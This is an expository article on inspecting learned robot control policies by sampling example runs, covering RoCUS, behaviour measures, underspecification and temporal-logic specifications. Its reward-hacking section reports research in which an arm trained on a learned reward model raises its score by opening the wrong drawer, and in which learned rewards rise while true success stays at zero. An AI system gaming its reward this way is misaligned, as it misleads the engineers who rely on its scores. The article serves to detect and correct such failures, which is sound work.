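# Inspecting Learned Robot Behaviour by Sampled Examples

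## What example-based inspection of a robot policy is

Example-based inspection is a way of finding out how a robot behaves by looking at particular runs. An inspector samples situations the robot could plausibly meet, runs the robot's control program in them (usually in a simulator), and studies the runs that show a chosen behaviour, such as jerky motion or passing close to an obstacle. Engineers need a method like this because a learned control program is typically a neural network, and nobody can tell how the robot will move by reading the numbers inside it.

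Suppose an engineer has trained a seven-jointed arm to reach for things at a table. A T-shaped divider stands on the table, and the arm has to bring its hand to a given point under the divider's top, on the left or right side. She tests it on a few hundred points, and it succeeds nine times out of ten. This success rate is based only on where the hand ended up, so she does not know whether the arm goes straight to the point or swings wide, how close the elbow comes to the divider, or whether the arm reaches both sides in the same way.

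*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) simulates this setting. The policy, also called the controller, is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. One policy in the paper is a small neural network that takes in 22 numbers: the joint angles, the hand's position, orientation and velocity, the target's position, and the offset from hand to target. It outputs seven numbers, a small movement for each joint, and the simulator repeats this at every step. A task is one situation, here a single target point. The task distribution gives the probability of each task. *RoCUS* draws the target uniformly from two boxes of space, one on each side of the divider.

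A rollout is one run of the policy on one task, and the path it produces is the trajectory. If neither the policy nor the physics is random, each task has exactly one trajectory. Otherwise the same task can produce different trajectories on different runs, and the inspector has to sample the randomness as well as the tasks.

The specification is whatever the engineer wrote down about what she wants, including the requirements, the training reward and the success test. Here it consists of a reward for getting the hand near the target and a check that it arrived. If the arm has a regular way of moving that nobody put into the training objective, that is emergent behaviour.

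Imitation learning fits a policy to recordings of an expert doing the task. Its simplest form, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation and the expert's action in it as a training example. Reinforcement learning lets the policy try actions and adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A vision-language-action policy is defined by its inputs and outputs rather than by how it is trained. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs low-level commands such as joint velocities. In the formulation of *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the instruction stays fixed for the whole run while the images change.

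None of this gives the engineer a stored movement that she could replay and approve. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that even imitation produces a mapping from situations to actions, not a recording of one sequence of movements. Nor can she approve the policy just by watching the demonstrations, because small errors can carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations hardly covered.

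Policies with similar success rates can move very differently. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) had several policies pack a box with two simulated arms. A vision-language-action policy called π0.5 succeeded in 54% of runs, and ACT, a policy trained by imitation for that one task, succeeded in 48%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the success rates alone don't distinguish the two. But the hand paths averaged 4.6 metres for π0.5 and 1.7 metres for ACT, and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 27.6 m/s³ for π0.5 and 6.8 m/s³ for ACT. The averages seem to include failed runs, so part of the gap may come from how each policy fails, which is a reason to look at individual runs and not just collect better averages. Across all eight RoboEval tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 other comparisons.

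According to *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), most manipulation studies still rely mainly on success or failure. A cup that arrives smoothly gets the same label as one that arrives after several retries and some abrupt motions.

Jerk and path length are examples of a behaviour function, written $b(\tau, t)$, which takes a trajectory $\tau$ and a task $t$ and gives one number. For average jerk Zhou and colleagues use

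$$b(\tau,t)=\frac{1}{\|\tau\|}\int_\tau \|\dddot{x}\|\,ds,$$

where $x$ is the robot's position, the three dots mark its third derivative in time, and $\|\tau\|$ is the length of the path. Dividing by the length keeps long paths from scoring high merely for being long. *Shades of Success* (2026) lists other measures now in use, among them completion time, collisions and object slips. A behaviour function need not be a formula at all. Liu and colleagues trained a model to grade a run from its video and a summary of its motion, and on test runs its ranking correlated at 0.81 with the experts' ranking.

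### The inspection loop

An inspection has five steps. Zhou and colleagues applied all five to one of their own controllers, which reached its target in fewer than 15% of runs. The controller was a formula, not a neural network. It steered only the tip of the hand, and a second program calculated the joint angles. When they simulated the hand without the arm, the controller succeeded every time.

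1. Choose the tasks. They kept the target points already described, spread evenly over both sides of the divider.
2. Define the behaviour, which means a behaviour function and the value of it to look for. They took the final distance between hand and target, and looked for small values. (With a controller that nearly always fails, the successes are the thing to explain.)
3. Draw examples. They sampled targets that were both likely under the task distribution and strong in the chosen behaviour.
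4. Read the examples. Every sampled target lay on the left. They traced this to the way the arm is built: on the right, the forearm or elbow is more prone to catch on the edge of the divider while the hand itself is still clear.
5. Test the reading. If it is correct, giving the divider a wider berth ought to rescue the right side. They raised the margin at its edges from 10 to 20 centimetres and sampled again, and now the successes fell on both sides.

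They call the improvement drastic but give no number. Still, the fifth step was useful here, because the reading implied that a particular change would help on a particular side, and the change did help there.

An inspector can mistake a chance pattern for a real one, or can be wrong about the cause of a real one. Zhou and colleagues had to consider both possibilities in a simpler experiment, where a network trained by imitation steered a point-sized robot across a flat arena full of obstacles. The sampled paths mostly kept to the left. The researchers restarted the sampling many times, independently, and the paths still favoured the left, which is good evidence that the preference belongs to the policy. They argued that because the network's architecture is symmetric, the imbalance must come from chance in the data or the training. That seems right, but training the network again from a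 different random start would test this directly.

If a reading fails its test, the engineer returns to the second step and looks for a different behaviour. A repaired controller needs a fresh inspection, because the repair may have changed other aspects of its movement.

### Two meanings of "example-based"

A software engineer is likely to take the name to mean the opposite of what it means here. In software, example-based tests assert specific outputs for specific inputs, and *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) adds that developers or an AI choose those inputs in advance and write them into the test. In property-based testing, the programmer instead states a property that should hold for every valid input, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. *Teralizer* (2025) illustrates the difference with the absolute-value function. The assertion abs(0) = 0 checks one input, whereas the property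 abs(x) = x should hold for every x from zero upwards.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) writes the general form as

$$\forall x \in X:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)),$$

which reads: for every input $x$ that meets the precondition, the property $P$ holds of $x$ and the program's output $f(x)$. The set $X$ is usually too large to go through, so the tool tries a sample. Hypothesis, a widely used tool for the Python language, draws 100 inputs unless the programmer sets another number.

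Example-based inspection of a robot is much closer to property-based testing than to example-based testing. *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) divides a property-based test into three parts: a generator of inputs, a body that runs the program and collects data, and an assertion that the property holds. In example-based inspection, the task distribution serves as the generator, and the rollout and behaviour function serve as the body. There is no equivalent of the assertion, because the engineer doesn't have to know beforehand how much jerk is too much, or even that jerk will bother her.

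The two practices also differ in which examples a person looks at. When a property-based test fails, the tool shrinks the failing input to a simpler one that still fails (*Teralizer* mentions 776,837 shrinking to 1), since simple cases are easier to debug. The simplest task that brings out a robot's behaviour might never occur in its working life, so inspection of the kind that Zhou and colleagues propose favours likely tasks. "Scripted test suite" is the less confusing name for the hand-written cases that robotics also uses.

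### From image classifiers to robots

The method began with image classifiers, networks that assign a probability to each possible label for an image. People usually study a classifier on its test set, the labelled images that its developers kept out of training. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, argued that a test set may hold very few of the cases worth studying. In the 15,000 test images of CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, they looked for four kinds of confident error, meaning a wrong label given a probability of at least 85%. They found 28 in total, and none of the kind in which the classifier reports two cylinders that are not there. They found more in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 84 confident errors in 10,000 test images. But when they relabelled those 84 images by hand, they found that 60 had been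 mislabelled and the classifier had been right.

Their remedy was to sample images to order. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output on image $x$, $p(x)$ for how probable the image is, and $p^*$ for the output they want to see. They sample from

$$p(x \mid f(x)=p^*) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(f(x)=p^* \mid x),$$

which favours probable images on which the output hits the target. Exact hits are so rare that a sampler with no credit for near misses has nothing to steer by. So Booth and colleagues also gave weight to images whose output came close, with the weight falling off along a normal curve of standard deviation 0.05. For CLEVR, a random walk then made small changes to a scene, keeping or rejecting each one, and they stopped it after 500 samples at just under four seconds apiece.

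One way to find confident errors is to remove every sphere from the distribution of scenes, then search for scenes that the classifier confidently labels as containing one sphere. Any scene found this way is an error because it contains no spheres. In one such scene, which had only cylinders and cubes, the classifier gave "one sphere" a confidence of 97.1%. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted a small red cylinder. Deleting that cylinder reduced the confidence to 0.1%.

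Some results were less clear. In a scene without cubes, the classifier assigned 93.5% confidence to "one cube". Removing a red metal cylinder lowered this more than removing any other object did, but only to 29.0%, so something else in the scene was contributing. The sampling did produce the two-cylinder errors that the test set lacked, but the samples for that target averaged about 55% confidence, short of the 100% that Booth and colleagues had aimed for.

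Another of their results resembles the engineer's trouble with her success rate. They compared two digit classifiers, one of which had undergone an extra procedure to adapt it to handwriting. The adapted classifier was more accurate overall, 71% against 61%, but less accurate on images sampled because the classifier was highly confident about them, 72% against 80%. The figures for confident cases rest on about a hundred hand-labelled images per classifier, so that gap could well be due to chance. Still, the adapted classifier's ten-point overall lead did not visibly carry over to those cases.

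Booth and colleagues named robot control as a possible next use, and three of them took it up in *RoCUS*, to their knowledge the first application of "transparency by example" to robot tasks. Both papers circulated in 2020 and appeared at conferences in 2021. In *RoCUS*, a task replaces the image, and the behaviour value of the trajectory replaces the classifier's confidence. With no spheres present, every confident "sphere" was clearly a mistake, but a robot that keeps passing obstacles on the left has not made a mistake in that sense. The engineer can learn from the examples that it does so, and then she has to decide whether it is a problem.

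## How a policy can satisfy its specification and still behave badly

A specification divides policies into those that meet it and those that don't. Write $\Pi$ for all the policies that an engineer's network could become through training, and $s(\pi)$ for the success rate of policy $\pi$ on the task distribution. If she requires a success rate of at least 95%, she will accept any policy in the set

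$$A=\{\pi\in\Pi : s(\pi)\ge 0.95\}.$$

This set is usually large, since an arm can get from one place to another in many ways. Training gives her one member of the set. Which one depends on the training data, the design of the network, and the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when the policies in $A$ differ in ways that matter and the specification provides no basis for choosing among them.

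Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a desk, past an open laptop. It must put the cup down within 2 cm of a mark, within 10 seconds, without touching the laptop. The mark is in a different place in each task. An engineer trains two policies that differ only in their seeds and tries both on the same 100 tasks. Each passes 96. One, the wide policy, always keeps the cup 8 cm from the laptop. The other, the close policy, brings it within 1 cm whenever the mark is on the right.

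The specification only forbids contact, so a run that clears the laptop by 1 cm satisfies it just as a run that clears it by 8 cm does. Most people would rather have the wide policy at their desk, because a close pass becomes an accident if the laptop is a centimetre out of place or the coffee slops over the rim.

Zhou and colleagues contrast emergent behaviour with intentional behaviour, which the controller's objective explicitly optimises. "Intentional" refers to the engineer's intention, and the robot need not have any. If the engineer trained on her three requirements, then placement, time and contact are intentional, while clearance is emergent in both the wide policy (8 cm) and the close policy (1 cm). The difference in clearance came from luck with the seeds, so if she retrains the wide policy, she may lose the 8 cm without losing any of the 96 passes.

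Emergent behaviour can come from how the robot's joints are built, from chance in training, or from inductive bias, a network's tendency to learn some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The close policy might pass near the laptop because the elbow has little room on the right, or only because of the random seed used in training.

A policy can satisfy its specification and still behave badly because the specification leaves something out, because it rewards the wrong thing, or because the policy satisfies it only on tasks like the ones it trained on. The engineer needs to know which has happened, since each problem needs a different fix.

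### Requirements that leave something out

The close policy is an example of an omission, because nobody specified a clearance. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) looked for omissions of this kind in seven published robot policies. It ran the policies 50 times on each simulated kitchen or tabletop task and checked every run against safety rules that the ordinary success test does not include.

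Their rules concern the order of events as well as single moments. One of them is

$$\Box\big(\text{Grasped}\rightarrow(\text{Stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{Released})\big),$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot lets go. A program follows the run step by step and records each violation. Huang and colleagues then divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule came into play, so that a policy does not look safe merely because it attempts little.

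Failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, depending on the policy. But the successful runs also broke rules. In plating and serving tasks they had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with about 0.06 for all runs together. Huang and colleagues conclude that these runs reached the goal through unsafe contact. That may be right, but the figure pools all the rules, and a run that gets as far as serving the food may be subject to different rules than one that stalls at the first grasp. That difference alone could raise the figure. Either way, the success test counted runs with violations as clean successes.

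On the tabletop tasks, the policies that succeeded more often broke fewer rules per occasion (a correlation of −0.99). On the kitchen tasks, the more successful policies tended to break more (+0.66), but that correlation comes from five policies and could easily be chance. These results therefore don't show that more capable policies are generally less safe.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) pairs each task with a written safety specification and evaluates task completion and safety separately. A monitor observes the run without interfering, and the run continues after a violation, so a policy can complete the task but fail on safety, or the reverse. The separate safety result is useful to the engineer, but it covers only the hazards that someone wrote into the specification.

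### Requirements that reward the wrong thing

Sometimes the specification covers a bad behaviour but gives it credit it should not get. Training then moves the policy towards that behaviour. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking when the specification is a reward, and it can happen without any intention to cheat.

Robot engineers now often use a learned reward model, a network that scores a run from camera images and the written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Their reward model, Robometer, takes eight images from a run and outputs a probability of success. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs. In another 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer and pulled the upper drawer further open.

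Over five training runs against Robometer, the policy's successes rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the same starting policy was trained on the simulator's record of task progress instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The difference also appeared on a real Franka arm, in 120 trials per reward. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

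An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen it go up. If she had also tested Robometer on the starting policy's runs, she would probably have been satisfied, because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, that figure fell to 54%, little better than chance. The weakness hardly affects the overall figure because only about one failure in six involved the wrong drawer, and most of the others were easy to score low.

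The growth of both outcomes follows from a standard result about training with a penalty for straying from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $r(\tau)$ is the reward for trajectory $\tau$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces trajectories with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\ \propto\ \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

When the penalty is strong, so that training changes the policy only a little, the share of runs with outcome $c$ is approximately

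$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}\right),$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's runs. An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. So both should grow, at the expense of the runs in which the arm achieved nothing much. Wrong-drawer runs didn't have to outscore successes, only the policy's usual fumbling. The formula is approximate for full training, which can also create movements that the starting policy never made, but it gets the direction right here.

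A policy can also game its reward without ever completing the task. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward predicted by a general vision-language model rose during training, but the policy never succeeded. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports the same pattern with GPT-5 and Gemini models supplying the reward. These failures are easier to catch than the drawer failure because anyone who measures true success will find none.

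### Requirements that the policy meets only on familiar tasks

A policy can also learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the goal in training, a failure called goal misgeneralization. When the two no longer coincide, the policy keeps pursuing the wrong one, often skilfully.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action policies on five tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They swapped the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the named object had stood during training, although the other object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

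This could mean that the policies had learned a fixed place to go for each familiar scene, or one for each object's name. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies still went to the place for the scene's original task, so the instruction made almost no difference. π0.5 and two related policies mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

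On the original LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 96.8% of the time (its developers' figure) and π0.5 96.7%. The policies follow different rules, neither of which the engineers wanted, but the success rates are too similar to distinguish the two policies.

*APT* shows why training leaves this open. Let $a$ be the action, $v$ the image and $\ell$ the instruction, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In many robot datasets each scene comes with nearly the same instruction every time, so anyone who sees the scene can guess the instruction, and $H(\ell\mid v)$ is at most some small number $\epsilon$. Then *APT* (2026) derives

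$$0\ \le\ H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\ \le\ H(\ell\mid v)\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

The middle quantity is how much the instruction helps predict the action. It equals the gap in training loss between the best policy that ignores instructions and the best policy that uses them. *LangForce* (2026) measured a similar gap in success rates. Across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a policy trained with the instructions hidden succeeded in 44.6% of runs, and one trained with the instructions visible succeeded in 47.8%.

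*APT* also argues that training drifts towards a policy that ignores instructions, because such a policy is simpler. The bound by itself shows only that ignoring the instruction carries little penalty, not that training favours doing so. π0.5 does respond to the instruction, though not in the way its makers wanted.

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside π0.5, where the instruction can influence the arm's movement by two routes. One runs through the image and carries information about where the named object is now, while the other runs directly from the words to the movement. By a stricter count that excluded reaches that could have been accidental, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy therefore uses the image, but the direct route often sends the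 arm to the object's old location. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked. When every object is where it was in training, both routes lead to the same spot, so the conflict between them can't be observed.

The same thing could happen with the cup. If the laptop stood in one spot throughout training, a policy might learn to swing wide of that spot instead of the laptop. If someone then moved the laptop 30 cm, the arm would still avoid the old spot and would hit the screen. The requirement not to touch the laptop was correct, and the policy would have failed it in any test with the laptop moved, so the problem called for other tasks rather than better wording.

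### Can people find the gaps by reading?

Perhaps a careful person could find the gaps by reading the specification before anyone trains a robot. Engineers sometimes write specifications in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on measured quantities with time limits. The cup task might come out as

$$F_{[0,10]}(m\le 2)\ \wedge\ G_{[0,10]}(d>0),$$

where $m$ is the cup's distance from the mark and $d$ its distance from the laptop, both in centimetres. $F_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds" and $G_{[0,10]}$ means "at every moment in the first 10 seconds". This looks like a fair translation, but it isn't. An arm that sweeps the cup across the mark and drops it on the floor satisfies the formula, because the cup was within 2 cm of the mark at some moment.

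In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people notice when a specification permits bad behaviour. Their 62 adult participants came from the general public and from research groups that work on formal specifications. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a starting position and a specification for the blue team's movements. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, which meant fetching a flag and bringing it home without running into a red player. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some plan that met it let blue lose.

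Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Participants did well on valid specifications but badly on those that allowed blue to lose, so they tended to make the more dangerous error of accepting a faulty specification. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the specification permitted. An engineer who reads the cup formula and pictures a sensible arm obeying it makes the same mistake. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with the subject were about equally confident whether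 they were right or wrong.

The experiment doesn't measure how professionals would do on a robot they know. The game was new to everyone, a wrong answer cost a participant at most 67 cents and a chance at a prize, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply the 45% to real validation work. On the other hand, their specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, which they consider simple compared with those of most mobile robots. They also searched for papers that claim people can interpret such formulas and found 25, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They propose, among other things, showing people example runs alongside the specification, but they did not test whether this helps.

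### Why not write a better specification?

Often the engineer should respond by writing a better specification. If she wants clearance, she can require it. Luo and colleagues show how well this can work. They changed the drawer reward so that, after each run, the simulator put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, produced the images again, and passed them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer now earned nothing. Successes rose by 14.1 points in training and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record.

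They could design this repair because they already knew about the wrong-drawer runs. Even then, a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudge the other drawers.

Luo and colleagues also offer a way to catch a bad reward before training. The engineer runs the starting policy, labels each run by its outcome, and checks whether the wrong-object runs score above the runs they compete with. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven of them were made before training. The check takes between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. But the engineer has to think of "wrong object" as a category before she can label runs with it, and on a real robot she has to watch the videos.

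Engineers should borrow from existing safety guidance, which reflects lessons from other people's accidents, but borrowed rules can still miss bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues took their safety categories from workplace-safety and food-hygiene guidance, and wrote the rules in terms of properties such as "fragile", so that one rule covers many objects and tasks. Their collision rule forbids unsafe contact, but it would allow the close policy's behaviour because that policy never touches the laptop in the runs it passes.

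Using more formal checks does not solve the problem either, because someone still has to find out whether what the checks rely on represents the real task. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and finds that formal checks can give the strongest guarantees, but only where the written criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its physics represent that task.

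Adding requirements can also create conflicts between them. Zhou and colleagues mention the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, in 2018. The company developing the car had reportedly been trying to give passengers a smoother ride. The death had several causes, and the smoothness effort may not have been the decisive one, but avoiding abrupt manoeuvres can conflict with braking hard for pedestrians.

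In the cup task, a rule that the arm must keep 5 cm from the laptop would exclude the close policy. It would also make the task impossible whenever the cup cannot reach the mark without coming within 5 cm of the laptop, and the engineer would have to decide what she wants in those cases. She can manage these problems once she knows that clearance is the issue, but because both policies passed 96 of 100 tasks, she would have to look at how the arm moved to find that out.

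## Choosing the tasks and defining the behaviour to look for

Before the engineer samples any runs of the cup-carrying arm, she has to choose a task distribution, which determines the situations she will see, and a behaviour function, which determines which runs she will look at. A bad choice of either can hide a problem no matter how many runs she samples.

### Which tasks to sample

The task distribution should represent the place where the robot will work, which may differ from where its makers developed it. Zhou and colleagues consider a self-driving car that will work only in New York City. A tester who looks for extreme cases might find that the car swerves very badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. This teaches her little, because cars in the city rarely go that fast and hardly ever meet farm animals. She would learn more from finding that the car, driving at ordinary city speed,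 swerves less violently when a pedestrian steps towards it.

The argument is based on how often a situation occurs, not on how much harm it could do. A person lying in the road is rare in New York too, but the tester would still want to know what the car does then. Zhou and colleagues claim only that typical cases matter at least as much as extreme ones, so their argument is not a reason to skip testing rare dangers.

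The most direct way to represent a workplace is to use records from it. If customers let the engineer log 500 deliveries, she can rerun the policy on those 500 arrangements of mark and laptop, or fit a distribution to them and draw new ones. Records contain combinations she might not have thought of. For example, the mark and the laptop may move together because people like their coffee near the hand they type with. But a new robot has no records, and a situation that arises once in a thousand deliveries has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 records. Records can also be skewed. If people have learned to clear the desk before they call the arm, the log will show only clear desks.

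Without records, the engineer can spread the tasks evenly over a range, as Zhou and colleagues did when they scattered 15 obstacle points uniformly over a central square in a flat arena. Even coverage is good for questions about the policy itself, such as whether it treats left and right alike, because the tasks favour neither side. But it uses many runs on situations that may never occur, and it can't show the effect of anything the engineer kept fixed. Every arena had 15 obstacle points and the same start and goal, so the experiment can't show how the robot behaves in a nearly empty arena.

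Whether tasks are spread evenly also depends on which quantity the tester samples. If she draws a car's speed evenly between 0 and 60 mph, half her tasks are above 30 mph. If she instead draws the braking distance evenly over the corresponding range, three quarters of her tasks are above 30 mph, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

She can also widen the distribution beyond anything she expects, to find out where the policy stops working. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose policies on simulated household objects placed among clutter, under covers and inside containers. Success at picking up the target fell by more than half when five or more other objects were close to it, compared with when none were. In a sample of 200 scenes, the paper traced nearly all of the drop to the robot going for the wrong object, a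 problem that tests on tidy tables alone would probably have missed.

Some widened tasks may be impossible, and failing one of those doesn't count against the policy. Guru and colleagues therefore kept a scene only if a planning program with privileged information about it could complete the task. This filter is sensible for measuring success, but it would also remove tasks where the arm cannot reach the mark safely, and the cup engineer may want to know what her arm does in those. Widening the tasks too far can also make the results uninformative. All five policies failed in all 500 scenes where the object was inside a container, and Guru and colleagues left those scenes out of their closer analysis.

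For the cup arm, she should draw the main sample from records (or her best guess at them) and a second sample from a widened distribution. She should keep the two apart because a close pass in the second might require a laptop position that no customer uses, and pooling the samples would make that pass look more typical than it is.

### Writing a behaviour as a formula

Many behaviour functions add up some quantity along the robot's path. If $V(x)$ is the value of that quantity when the robot is at $x$, and $ds$ is a tiny step along the path, the general form that Zhou and colleagues give is

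$$b=\int_\tau V(x)\,ds \qquad\text{or}\qquad b=\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau V(x)\,ds.$$

The left-hand version is a total, and the right-hand version divides by the path length $\lVert\tau\rVert$ to give an average. Six of their measures are listed below, where $d(x)=\min_{x_o\in\mathcal{O}}\lVert x-x_o\rVert$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of any obstacle.

| Behaviour | Formula | Meaning |
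|---|---|---|
| Length | $\int_\tau 1\,ds$ | How far the robot travels |
| Average jerk | $\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \lVert\dddot{x}\rVert\,ds$ | How abruptly its acceleration changes |
| Straight-line deviation | $\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \lVert x-\mathrm{proj}(x)\rVert\,ds$ | How far it strays from the line between start and end; $\mathrm{proj}(x)$ is the point on that line nearest to $x$ |
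| Obstacle clearance | $\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau d(x)\,ds$ | Its average distance from the nearest obstacle |
| Near-obstacle speed | $\dfrac{\int_\tau \lVert\dot{x}\rVert/d(x)\,ds}{\int_\tau 1/d(x)\,ds}$ | Its average speed, with more weight on places near obstacles |
| Legibility | $\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau p(g\mid x)\,ds$ | How well one can predict its goal $g$ from its current state |

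Near-obstacle speed is the robot's average speed along its path, weighted by $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Suppose a robot covers half its path at 1 m/s, a metre from any obstacle, and the other half at 0.1 m/s, 10 cm from one. Its unweighted average speed is 0.55 m/s. The weights are 1 and 10, so its near-obstacle speed is $(1\times1+10\times0.1)/11\approx0.18$ m/s, which is lower because the robot slowed down where a collision was likely.

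The engineer has to decide what $x$ stands for, such as the position of the hand or the full set of joint angles. If she measures clearance only at the hand, she will miss an elbow that brushes the laptop. Zhou and colleagues' robot arm had this kind of trouble with the table divider.

Legibility is harder to define, and Zhou and colleagues used a different measure in each experiment. In the arena, they used the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of its target. The least legible paths were mostly long detours around obstacles in the middle. But a person who can see the obstacle may easily guess where such a robot is going, so this measure partly reflects how crowded the arena is. For the arm, they measured how far the hand strayed onto the side of the divider opposite the target. They found no illegible motion in 2,000 targets with the trained network, but by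 this definition an arm that stays on the target's side is perfectly legible even if nobody can tell which of two points there it is reaching for.

After writing the formula, the engineer chooses whether to look for large values, small values, or a particular value. For example, she could look for road conditions that make a commute last an hour. She can also compare two policies by defining a behaviour function on a pair of trajectories for the same task, one from each policy. For the two cup policies, she could subtract one policy's clearance from the other's and look for tasks where the difference is large.

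### How a measure can mislead

Suppose the cup travels 95% of its path 20 cm from the laptop and the other 5% just 1 cm from it. Its average clearance is

$$0.95\times20+0.05\times1=19.05\ \text{cm}.$$

A path that stays 19 cm away throughout averages 19 cm, so by this measure the safer path looks slightly worse. A search for low average clearance would miss the runs the engineer is worried about. The smallest clearance does separate the two paths, at 1 cm against 19 cm. But a single faulty reading can determine it, so it helps to also record what share of the path lies within, say, 5 cm.

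Averaging over path length also ignores time. An arm that stops for a minute with the cup 1 cm from the laptop adds nothing to the integral, because the path doesn't get longer. If hovering matters, she should integrate over time instead.

A failed run may also score well. An arm that freezes halfway has a short path, which might also be smooth. Wan and colleagues likewise note that a smooth trajectory can fail a task that a jerky one completes. She should therefore record success alongside every other measure.

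### Rules that give a margin

Temporal-logic rules can capture the order and timing of events, which an average along the path cannot. They can also give a graded score instead of a yes or no. This score, called the satisfaction margin or robustness, is positive if a run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and its size is the run's distance from the boundary between the two.

Take the earlier cup formula (within 2 cm of the mark at some moment, clear of the laptop at every moment). Suppose that at four successive checks the cup is 30, 12, 3 and 0.5 cm from the mark, and 15, 6, 1 and 9 cm from the laptop. "At some moment" takes the best value, "at every moment" takes the worst, and "and" takes the smaller of the two results:

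$$\min\Big(\max_t\,(2-m_t),\ \min_t\, d_t\Big)=\min(1.5,\ 1)=1\ \text{cm}.$$

The close pass determines the margin here, whereas averaging would have reduced its effect. But the placement margin can never exceed 2 cm, so the overall margin cannot either. Two runs that clear the laptop by 3 cm and 8 cm could therefore get the same score. For an inspection, computing a separate margin for each requirement is better.

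Requiring the goal to hold for a set time excludes runs in which the arm merely sweeps the cup across the mark. *SPECOLA* (2026) applied such a rule to 47 simulated runs of a two-mug task that a benchmark had counted as successes. It reran each one and let the policy continue for one more second. The goal held for that whole second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one of the others, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. Some of those other runs might have ended well given more time, but the benchmark labelled them successes too early to tell.

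Margins also let an inspector rank violations by severity. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores each run by how far its worst violation went past the limit. Among the fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, between 18% and 28% of runs broke a safety rule.

All of this requires values for $m$ and $d$. A simulator provides them exactly, but on a real desk they have to be estimated from camera and force-sensor data. Huang and colleagues name this estimation as the main obstacle to using their rules on hardware.

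### People and models as judges

Nobody has a good formula for whether an arm looks hesitant or handles a cup carelessly. A person can judge this by comparing two runs, or by plotting the robot's progress over the course of a video. But this takes a lot of effort, and Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that people usually compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to tell them apart with confidence.

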